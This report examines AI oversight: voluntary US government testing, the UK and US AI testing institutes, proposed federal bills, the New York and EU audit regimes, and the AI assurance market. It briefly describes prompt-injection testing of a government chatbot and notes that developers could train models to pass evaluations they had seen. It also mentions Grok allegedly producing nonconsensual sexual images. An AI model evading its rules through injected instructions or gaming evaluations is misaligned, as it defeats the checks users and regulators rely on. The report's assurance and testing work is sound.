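The federal government began with voluntary testing. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. The lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

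In practice, the voluntary system has not been fully voluntary. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Because of this, the legal publication Lawfare described the system in October as a de facto licensing system.

Outsiders cannot see the rules of this system. In September a coalition asked the administration to publish the framework, arguing in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needs it to write good laws. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Secret testing may help officials protect the country, but it gives a hospital or a bank no basis for trusting a model, because nobody tells them what the government tested or found.

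The administration has also turned to private auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. On 3 December, the companies and the leaders of the government's AI task force agreed that the companies would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies' deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The auditors may therefore be in place before anyone has settled the standards for the controls they will examine. The accord is nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety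 Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), so a company that misses a deadline does not break the law.

### State institutes can test but not compel

Two government bodies specialise in testing advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its researchers test leading models, sometimes before release, for abilities such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and try to get around the models' safeguards. They also publish research and free testing software. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, runs similar tests, focusing on national security.

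Both do work that few universities or assurance firms could match, but they depend on developers' cooperation. Neither has its own legal power to demand a model, order a repair or stop a release. The Commerce Department, not CAISI, holds the export control powers that the government used against Anthropic. CAISI is also fragile, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it without an act of Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A later secretary could presumably abolish it in the same way.

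Members of Congress have proposed several ways to strengthen CAISI. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI reports that it would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and had it license private "independent verification organisations" (IVOs) to audit developers. The draft also included a three-year restriction on state AI laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

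Three newer proposals had appeared by December, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would leave the testing to IVOs.

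The SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

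The strongest argument for placing evaluators inside AI companies is that they could test models before the companies use them internally. A company may use a powerful model for its own research long before it sells access, when no customer or university researcher can examine it. Illinois addresses this with a confidential summary of the company's own risk assessments, normally every three months. An evaluator on the premises could examine the model itself and ask for another test the same day. But officials who spend every day with a company's engineers may come to share their view of what is normal, or hope for a job there. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce that danger.

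The government would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different proposal, in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it. The developer can go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline, so an understaffed agency would not delay releases. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch. That fits what Stein and colleagues found in other critical industries with few companies, though they estimate that the work would still take hundreds of staff.

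Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. None of the three proposals has passed. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

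## What happened where independent audits became compulsory?

Two laws have required independent audits for long enough to produce a public record. New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to hiring tools since July 2023. Few employers have published audits, and outsiders cannot tell how many required audits are missing. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to the largest online platforms and search engines. All of the first 19 services published their initial audit reports in late 2024, but their auditors used such different tests that the results are hard to compare.

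### What New York employers must audit

The New York law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same tool while only one needs an audit.

That employer must tell applicants about the tool, as well as having it audited every year and publishing a summary. Violations carry penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). But the law doesn't limit how much a tool may favour one group, so an employer whose tool does so strongly still complies as long as it publishes the figures and notifies applicants, although other discrimination laws still apply.

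The main measure is the impact ratio, as in the Harver audit. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which is the four-fifths threshold. If the tool had advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold.

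Many tools score applicants instead of choosing them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose six men and six women apply, and three of each score above the median. The women's share divided by the men's is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the two highest scorers and both are men, the audit won't show that no woman got an interview.

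Another problem is that the auditor leaves out applicants who don't state their sex or race. Suppose 20 more people had applied in the first example without stating their sex. The published ratio would still be 0.8. But if all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's actual selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120 = 0.33 and their ratio 0.67. If the tool advanced all 20 women, their rate would be 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5 and their ratio 1.0.

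### Why a missing audit did not prove a breach

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 students at Cornell University, who searched for audits in the autumn of 2023 as a job applicant might. The students had up to 30 minutes to look through each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed employers to ask about any audits the students had missed.

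Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. In unsuccessful searches, the students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages.

These figures do not show that 95 per cent of employers broke the law. An employer without a visible audit might not use such a tool, or might use one but give it too little weight for the law to apply. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have hidden the report in an obscure part of its website, or never have heard of the law. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider cannot tell which applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right,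 but outsiders could not check their claims.

The sample has limits too. It consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. But a much longer search also found few audits. Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours on it and by November 2024 had found 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies.

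Some employers probably kept bad results to themselves. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers had a financial incentive to do this, because a single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a far more expensive discrimination case. In the audits that the Cornell study collected, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level.

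Employers clearly don't suppress every unfavourable number, since 53 per cent of the 116 audits in the larger collection include at least one ratio below 0.8. (One report can contain several audits because it can cover several tools or jobs.) However, each audit lists many ratios, and a single low one is enough to place it in the 53 per cent. Harver's audit would count because of its ratio for men of two or more races, a group of eight.

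### What the published audits were worth

Many of the audits that employers did publish contain little evidence of how their own tools treat applicants. An employer may rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, even if it contributed little or none of it. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, as happened in 16 per cent of reports. Gerchick and colleagues found that some of this test data consisted of randomly generated scores for imaginary applicants, which cannot show whether the tool treats men and women alike.

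Auditors also disagreed about how to calculate impact ratios. The ratio divides a group's rate by that of the most-selected group, so it should never exceed one, yet 54 per cent of the audits contained at least one ratio that did. This was usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

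Missing data weakened the audits most. In 83 per cent of them, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. In the Eightfold audit described earlier, about seven in ten applications had no recorded gender. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go if every unidentified applicant belonged to the group in question, as in the example of the 20 women. On that assumption, which they acknowledge is extreme, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unidentified applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent, which still makes many reported passes doubtful.

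Audit firms have noticed some of these problems too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their firm, Eticas, built to automate the audits. They list unreliable data and the narrow choice of demographic groups among the issues that other cities should address before copying the law.

### The city rarely checked

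The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints. It received two between July 2023 and June 2025 (Hoodline, 2026). The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement over that period and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department.

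The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. DLA Piper reports that department officials had neither followed their own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. Neither a low number of complaints nor a clean review by the department was therefore good evidence that employers were complying.

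The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview companies and watch demonstrations of their tools. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become its commissioner. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and expects more aggressive investigations, including of algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine, in a speech shortly before a city council hearing on AI in October 2026, outlined a strategy for regulating AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws.

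A council bill from May 2026 would create an office to take complaints about AI and refer cases for enforcement, and City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. These measures address weak enforcement, but an employer can still decide for itself that the audit law does not apply.

### How the European audits work

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year. The rule applies to those the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The auditor must not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters for a year before or after the audit, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends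 on the result.

The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the DSA, including the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. The opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. In either of the last two cases, the auditor recommends changes and the platform must publish a response. The Commission receives the full report, and the public gets a version without confidential material.

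Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round of audits. KPMG, an accounting firm that carries out some of these audits, reports that 18 of the 19 services received an adverse or qualified opinion. A qualified opinion means that the auditor was satisfied apart from specified exceptions, and 178 obligations leave many chances for an exception, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. It does show that auditors were willing to criticise the companies that paid them.

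### Different tests for the same rule

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four reports from the first round of audits: EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok. All four platforms use algorithms called recommender systems to choose what each user sees next, and the DSA requires the platforms to give users some control over the recommendations.

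EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings influenced them, but it did not report the size of the effect. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that users could find and change the settings, and its two reports were nearly identical. KPMG said it could not obtain enough evidence that TikTok's settings had worked throughout the period, because it could not assess every change to the system.

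TikTok received a negative conclusion and the other platforms received positive ones, but this may be because KPMG demanded more evidence, not because TikTok had the worst controls. Across the four reports, Solarova and colleagues found that auditors who admitted the limits of their tests gave negative conclusions, while positive conclusions came with unsupported claims of success. If platforms notice this pattern, they will have a reason to prefer less demanding auditors.

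The auditors also disagreed about protections for children. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. For Meta's platforms, EY accepted users' stated age as sufficient, so a child who enters a false birth date counts as an adult. EY said YouTube could classify minors and adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no method or error rate. KPMG gave no opinion on TikTok's wider duty to protect minors, because the Commission was already investigating the company on that subject.

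Solarova and colleagues blame methods from financial auditing. The auditors inspected documents, interviewed managers and watched procedures at one point in time, which suits an accounting control that rarely changes. A recommender system keeps learning from new data, so a setting that works in March may not work in June. The researchers propose using simulated users to test platforms, a kind of research they do themselves.

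Vague criteria made matters worse. The DSA does not define several key terms, so platforms and auditors supplied their own definitions. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), a critique by researchers, welcomed that some reports at least disclosed the benchmarks platforms had set for themselves. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026), which examined reports on 19 services, places the audits in a longer campaign for someone to verify the figures platforms publish about themselves.

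### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

The second round of audits covered 21 platforms and two search engines, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Duties on content moderation (removing or restricting users' posts) drew the most negative opinions. KPMG also noted that regulators were concentrating on systemic risk.

Companies have been publishing their third round of risk reports under the Digital Services Act since late 2026, and some reports are still to come. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, which they had not done the year before. Snapchat, for example, now assesses the risk of criminals recruiting children. Specific criteria from a regulator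 seem to have changed what companies assess, though not necessarily what happens to children on their platforms.

Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The case is an encouraging sign that auditors are willing to fail a client, but the first failure did not change Pornhub's policy.

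The platforms' own risk assessments can also direct attention away from their products. X is under investigation over whether its chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent. According to Scott and Jahangir, X accepts in its 2026 assessment that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly discusses images made elsewhere. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but did not make clear how many it had missed. An auditor's estimate of that number would be very useful.

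The Commission can act regardless of what the auditor concludes. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) describes how the Commission requests information and opens investigations. The Commission has fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes this year's enforcement as a test of the companies' risk assessments, especially on children's safety and addictive design.

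### Which features worked

| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employers judge whether the law covers their tool | The Commission designates services by number of users |
| Criteria | One prescribed ratio, with no pass mark | Many duties, some with undefined terms |
| Auditor | The employer hires and pays an auditor with no financial interest in it | The platform hires and pays, with limits on other services, tenure and fees |
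| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | A public version, with the full report going to the Commission |
| Enforcement | A city agency, up to $1,500 per violation per day | The Commission, up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover |

The clearest lesson is that anyone can see whether an audit is missing when the Commission names the services that need one. New York could come closer to this by adopting Wright and colleagues' suggestion to cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. A public archive would also help, because Gerchick and colleagues often found that a new audit had replaced the old one at the same web address, which erased the record of earlier results.

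The evidence on criteria is more mixed. New York prescribed an exact calculation, but it leaves out the cut-off an employer uses. The European duties cover more important questions, but auditors often had no agreed way to answer them. Good criteria need a defined test, real data from the audited system and a stated margin of error. The Comptroller's review adds that regulators should recheck a sample of audits themselves.

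In both cases the audited company chooses its auditor, so neither case shows whether audits improve when someone else chooses. Oversight of auditors is a separate problem with its own evidence.

Supporters of the New York law can reply that counting published audits misses the law's main benefit. Wright and colleagues themselves think the law is most likely to work by making employers measure their tools and ask whether they need them. One company told them it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. That choice reduces bias from algorithms, but nobody audits the human recruiters who do the work instead.

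KPMG, which earns fees from the audits, says platforms have done "a wealth of work" to comply with the DSA. The claim is still plausible, since companies preparing for an auditor have to document what they do. Auditors can also point out that Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of four early reports, and that confidential annexes may contain the missing methods and error rates. The European Commission describes audits as one of several supervisory tools, so it never expected them to make platforms safe on their own.

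Neither law has produced evidence that hiring became fairer or platforms became safer. Comparing the laws also cannot isolate the effect of any one feature, because the EU law has larger fines, covers fewer and richer companies, and has a more powerful regulator. Both may be a poor guide to audits of advanced AI models. Illinois's SB 315 covers a few well-known developers, so null compliance should be less of a problem, but auditors will have to judge risks such as cyberattacks without a simple ratio or years of experience to rely on.

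ChatGPT will soon provide a closer test of compulsory audits for AI. In August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine. *Explaining VLOSE* (Rijo, 2026) puts its EU users at 159 million. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties. OpenAI must then have the service audited every year.

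## What do assurance firms sell, and what must AI companies give them?

Assurance firms sell audits that laws require, tests of whether a particular system works, and advice, training and software for managing AI. To test a system, a firm needs access to it, and often to the data, documents and staff behind it. Many companies are reluctant to give that access. Companies also check their own AI, and few see a reason to pay an outsider as well.

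### Who sells assurance

The large accountancy firms are extending their existing assurance services to AI. Mark Cankett, a partner at Deloitte, told an ICAEW conference for accountants in 2025 that AI assurance can establish whether a system works as its designers intended, whether its data represent the people it will serve, and whether its technical documents are accurate enough to audit. According to ICAEW, he thought accountants could reuse much of what they already have on quality control, ethics and conflicts of interest.

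The British Standards Institution (BSI) tests products, such as medical devices, and certifies organisations against standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages AI. A buyer needs to know which of these services a supplier has paid for, because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is only weak evidence that any one of the supplier's products is accurate.

Specialist start-ups often combine testing with advice. Holistic AI, which grew out of research at University College London, divides its work into technical tests, a review of controls and responsibilities, and a discussion of how much risk the client wants to take. Its chief executive, Emre Kazim, compares assurance to a medical diagnosis that leads to treatment. Combining the two roles may create a conflict of interest, because a firm that recommends changes to a system and then declares it sound is partly judging its own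 advice.

Non-profit organisations and universities evaluate AI too, but official market figures leave them out because they don't sell commercial services.

### What the market figures count

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to measure the British AI assurance market. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) puts it at 524 firms with 12,572 staff. Their gross value added (the value of what they produce minus the goods and services used to produce it) was an estimated £1.01 billion. Relative to the size of each country's economy, the British market was larger than those of the United States, Germany and France.

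Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in assurance. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms, and 33 are "in-house adopters", so Britain has fewer than 524 independent auditors. DSIT thinks developers may be the largest group because they know the most about their own models.

DSIT attributes 96 per cent of the workforce to specialists and developers. That leaves about 500 people for the other 215 firms, or two or three each, which seems low for a group that presumably includes the large accountancy firms.

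The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives a second count, of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", and credits it to the same 2024 analysis. It doesn't explain why the two counts differ. The most likely reason is that the larger count includes foreign firms that operate in Britain.

Frontier expected the market to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing as it had over the previous five years, even with many obstacles remaining. The roadmap gives a forecast of £18.8 billion if "barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". From 2024, the lower forecast requires growth of about 18 per cent a year and the higher one about 30 per cent. Both forecasts also start from old data. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts, lists what appears to be Frontier's contract for the study, which ended in March 2024. The trade association techUK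 still quoted the 2024 market size and the higher forecast in *One year on* (2026).

### One engagement, from scope to follow-up

In 2026 the interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg wanted citizens to be able to ask a chatbot about the state's crime statistics, which it had previously published as a PDF of several hundred pages. The chatbot looks up relevant passages and writes an answer based on them, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. A state election was weeks away, so a wrong answer could have been embarrassing, and the ministry hired the assurance firm Resaro to test the chatbot before launch. Resaro describes the job in *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, which it wrote for Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, academics and campaigners.

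The scope was the finished chatbot in its intended use, not just the language model inside it. Resaro took its criteria from its AI Solutions Quality Index, using twelve indicators for the chatbot that cover qualities such as factual accuracy, safety, security and efficiency. Resaro grades each indicator from A to E and does not combine the grades, because a good grade for accuracy could then hide a bad one for security.

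The client still has to decide which grades are good enough. For example, when Resaro assessed a tool that picks out abnormal chest X-rays, much of the work concerned where to set the threshold. A more sensitive setting misses fewer abnormalities but sends more healthy patients' scans to the front of the queue.

BSI instead starts from published standards. Its Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service examines a system's algorithms, models and data to verify that the system performs as intended, and measures bias using the standard ISO/IEC 24027. Measuring bias the same way across clients makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't determine how much bias is acceptable.

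The test plan turns each indicator into tests that a computer can run repeatedly. Resaro checked robustness by testing how the chatbot handled repeated questions, unusual spellings and questions about other subjects. It checked security by trying "prompt injection", in which a user types instructions designed to make a chatbot ignore its rules. Some attacks used a single message and others a whole conversation.

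One overall score can hide the cause of a fault. Resaro also tested a legal research tool that answers lawyers' questions from case law and legislation. It measured correctness, the share of points in a reference answer that the tool's response included, and faithfulness, the share of points in the response that the retrieved sources supported. Suppose a reference answer has five points and the tool gives only two of them, both supported by its sources. Its faithfulness is 2 ÷ 2 = 100 per cent, but its correctness is 2 ÷ 5 = 40 per cent. Resaro found that the real tool had high faithfulness, so it wasn't inventing law, but it often failed to retrieve the most relevant sources.

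The ministry received twelve grades, which formed the core of the recommendation to the minister. Officials could also read individual questions and answers to see where the chatbot performed poorly and whether that mattered.

The minister approved the launch, and Resaro says the chatbot has since performed in line with expectations. The company doesn't disclose the grades, define those expectations or describe any later tests, so outsiders cannot judge how good the chatbot is. The next step was clearer in the legal case, where the operator's engineers knew to work on the search function. Ideally, the assessor would then repeat the tests to check whether the fix worked.

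### A method that also examines the organisation

Resaro mostly tested what the systems did. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University present their method for outside assessors, which also examines how an organisation came to build a system. The assessor interviews leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and the people whom the system affects, and collects data, code, models and documents. The assessor then rates process and outcome separately at each stage of the system's life, from the original idea to monitoring.

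The whole system then receives one of four grades. Three range from falling short of basic expectations to meeting best practice, and the fourth is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". The fourth grade is sensible because it prevents a company from earning a better grade by withholding evidence against it.

The researchers tried the method on two systems. One was a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned. Four employees told the researchers that managers had pushed for the tool to show that the managers were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had adequately consulted the intended users, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". An assessment at the planning stage might have saved the firm the cost of building the tool.

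The other system, still in testing at a public agency, helped allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people. One, who used the tool, wanted to know how it affected people who needed housing, but the user had no way to find out. Staff turnover made the assessment harder, because three teams had worked on the system.

These discoveries were useful, but they came from interviews. The researchers did not collect either system's data, performance results or documents, so by their own scale neither pilot seems to have had adequate access. They also applied the method themselves and did not check whether the organisations later improved. Most of the six outside experts they asked considered the method sound, though one repeatedly called it too high-level and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. The accountancy firm PwC sponsors the university centre that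 funded the research.

### What developers and deployers check themselves

Companies do a lot of checking themselves. Developers test their systems while building them, when faults are usually cheaper to fix. Banks practise model risk management, in which staff who did not build a model check it before use and monitor its performance afterwards. When DSIT's researchers interviewed business leaders, some in finance saw value in adding AI to these existing processes. Some who worked on self-driving and connected vehicles already knew about assurance from vehicle safety testing.

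Business leaders are much less familiar with newer assurance methods. In a survey of 1,347 of them for DSIT, 98 per cent were familiar with risk assessments and 94 per cent with performance testing, but only 62 per cent with bias audits, 37 per cent with model cards and 35 per cent with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Model cards are short documents in which developers explain what a model is for, how they tested it and where it fails. They are one of the simplest ways to pass information down the supply chain, but they help only if the vendor or bank that receives them knows what they are.

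A deployer's best chance to demand evidence comes before it signs a contract. Resaro observes that buyers usually have only a demonstration, a benchmark score and the vendor's claims. At the ICAEW conference, Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute described the evaluations in system cards, OpenAI's published reports on its models, as useful first steps but very generic. A tool that transcribes medical consultations may score well on clean studio recordings but struggle with accents, background noise and interrupted sentences. A hospital could learn more by giving every bidder the same recordings from its own clinics, with patients' consent. It could then write the accuracy it needs into the contract.

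Few small organisations have the staff for this. DSIT developed a free self-assessment tool for them, AI Management Essentials, and hoped to build it into government purchasing. But a developer that assesses itself may still accept risks that its users would not.

### What different kinds of access reveal

The roadmap lists five kinds of information an assessor may need: the system's requirements and limits, its inputs and outputs, its algorithm and parameters, records of monitoring and changes, and documents about its management. An assessor can also interview staff, and each kind of access supports different conclusions.

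| Access | What the assessor can do | What the assessor can conclude | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Ask questions and mark the answers | How often the system failed these tests | Why it failed, and how it behaves with real users |
| Documents | Compare policies, test reports and change records with a standard | Whether the company has suitable procedures on paper | Whether staff follow them, and whether the system works |
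| Internals | Inspect the training data, code and model, and repeat tests | Where some faults come from, and whether the data leave groups out | How people use the system at work |
| Staff | Interview managers, engineers and users | Why the company built the system, and whether people understand their duties | Anything staff have forgotten or prefer not to mention |

More technical access cannot always replace talking to people. An assessor who read every line of the document-tagging tool's code would not have learned from it that managers had pushed for the tool to look up to date. Interviews have limits too, because the people who ran the legal research tool might have insisted that it found the right cases whether or not it did.

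An assessor may also need only a little more than the outputs. To measure faithfulness, Resaro had to compare the legal tool's answers with the passages the tool had retrieved, but it did not need the model's parameters. Outside researchers often have only the answers, from which they could have seen that the answers were incomplete but could not have traced the fault to the search function. A report should therefore state what access the assessor had and draw only conclusions that this access supports.

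### Why companies refuse, and how they could share safely

Companies worry that an assessor will leak trade secrets, such as a model's training data. They may also put product deadlines first or not realise that their system is risky. Some cannot hand over good records because they never kept any. The roadmap adds that companies without a clear list of what an assessor needs may reasonably fear giving away too much, since unnecessary copies of personal data or code create a security risk.

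A precise request would therefore help both sides. To test how the bank's chatbot handles missed payments, an assessor needs the bank's rules, a record of updates and a sample of relevant conversations with the names removed, but not every customer's account history. The government has asked a group of professional and standards bodies to list the information each type of assurance requires, as a basis for guidelines.

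Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, could safeguard some of the rest. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted them for running evaluations. In principle, a developer can put its model into an enclave and an assessor can add the test questions, and neither can copy what the other brought. The questions need protection too, because a developer who saw them could train the model to pass. Enclaves could be especially valuable in audits of frontier developers, whose models would be attractive to thieves. But they don't help when records are missing or engineers are unavailable for interview.

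Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* suggests that buyers could push developers to give assurance firms access by demanding assured products, but that governments may have to act more directly. A large bank or health service could probably insist on access as a condition of purchase, but a small firm buying a standard product has little bargaining power.

### Why few companies buy

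Frontier Economics estimated that customers might be willing to spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more on assurance than the British market was earning. The range is too wide to show much more than a belief that demand could grow. The consultancy's *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* names four obstacles to growth.

The market for AI assurance faces four problems. The first is information asymmetry, because buyers cannot easily tell a careful audit from a superficial one and have no established quality mark to go by. The second is that assurance has "positive externalities", meaning the company pays the whole bill while its customers and the public share the benefit. The third is uncertainty about the AI market, which makes it tempting to wait. The fourth is coordination failure, in which assurance firms wait for buyers before training staff while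 buyers wait for trained staff.

Many people who work on assurance favour legal requirements. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* describes a workshop that Partnership on AI held with the UK's National Physical Laboratory in Glasgow in March 2026. Of those attending, 52 per cent named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. When asked for the most promising remedies, 46 per cent of 76 respondents chose legislation, and 41 per cent chose public registers of AI uses and reporting of incidents. The poll is better evidence of what sellers and policy specialists want than of what would persuade customers.

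A lawyer at a large car company, a potential customer for assurance firms, said in an interview with the Carnegie Mellon researchers that they could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams often know the business and the system better. This is only one opinion, but it identifies a problem that greater awareness of AI's risks would not fix, since a company may understand the risks very well and still prefer to use its own staff.

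Customers in defence and security have stronger reasons to use outside assurance firms. Researchers at Imperial College London found that government bodies in these sectors want third-party assurance because they lack skilled staff and resources, value independent tests and may get a better price. But confusing services, barriers to sharing information, a lack of funding and slow purchasing limit demand.

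Assurance firms that rely on legal duties for work could lose it, because governments can remove those duties. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) warned that the US federal government was reviewing AI rules in order to rescind some of them. Illinois has since passed a law requiring audits of frontier developers, but it will bring assurance firms work from only a handful of clients.

### Where the 38 per cent figure came from

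Buyers have good reason to worry about quality, but one statistic the UK government uses to show this is weak. Its roadmap suggests that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm, and presents this as evidence that some assurance tools on the market don't work. The figure comes from *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a study for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group.

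VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* gives the sample as 18 tools, so probably seven had problems (7 ÷ 18 = 38.9 per cent). Kaye and Dixon counted any tool that mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that scholars had found problematic, for instance when people use them outside their original context. They could therefore count a guide even if nobody had used the measure or been harmed by it.

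Kaye and Dixon, who finished their research in October 2023, also concentrated on tools that governments and international bodies use, promote or list, including written guidance and questionnaires as well as software. Their finding is a reason to be cautious about official toolkits, especially since, according to VentureBeat, some of the tools and techniques were developed or distributed by companies that build many AI systems, such as Microsoft, IBM and Google. The finding does not give a failure rate for the products that assurance firms sell.

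### Monitoring after launch

Assurance firms told Pratt that customers request post-deployment monitoring less than any other service. This is probably because a launch creates a deadline and a decision to justify, as it did for the minister in Baden-Württemberg. Monitoring has no such deadline, costs money for as long as the system runs, and may reveal problems with a product that people already use.

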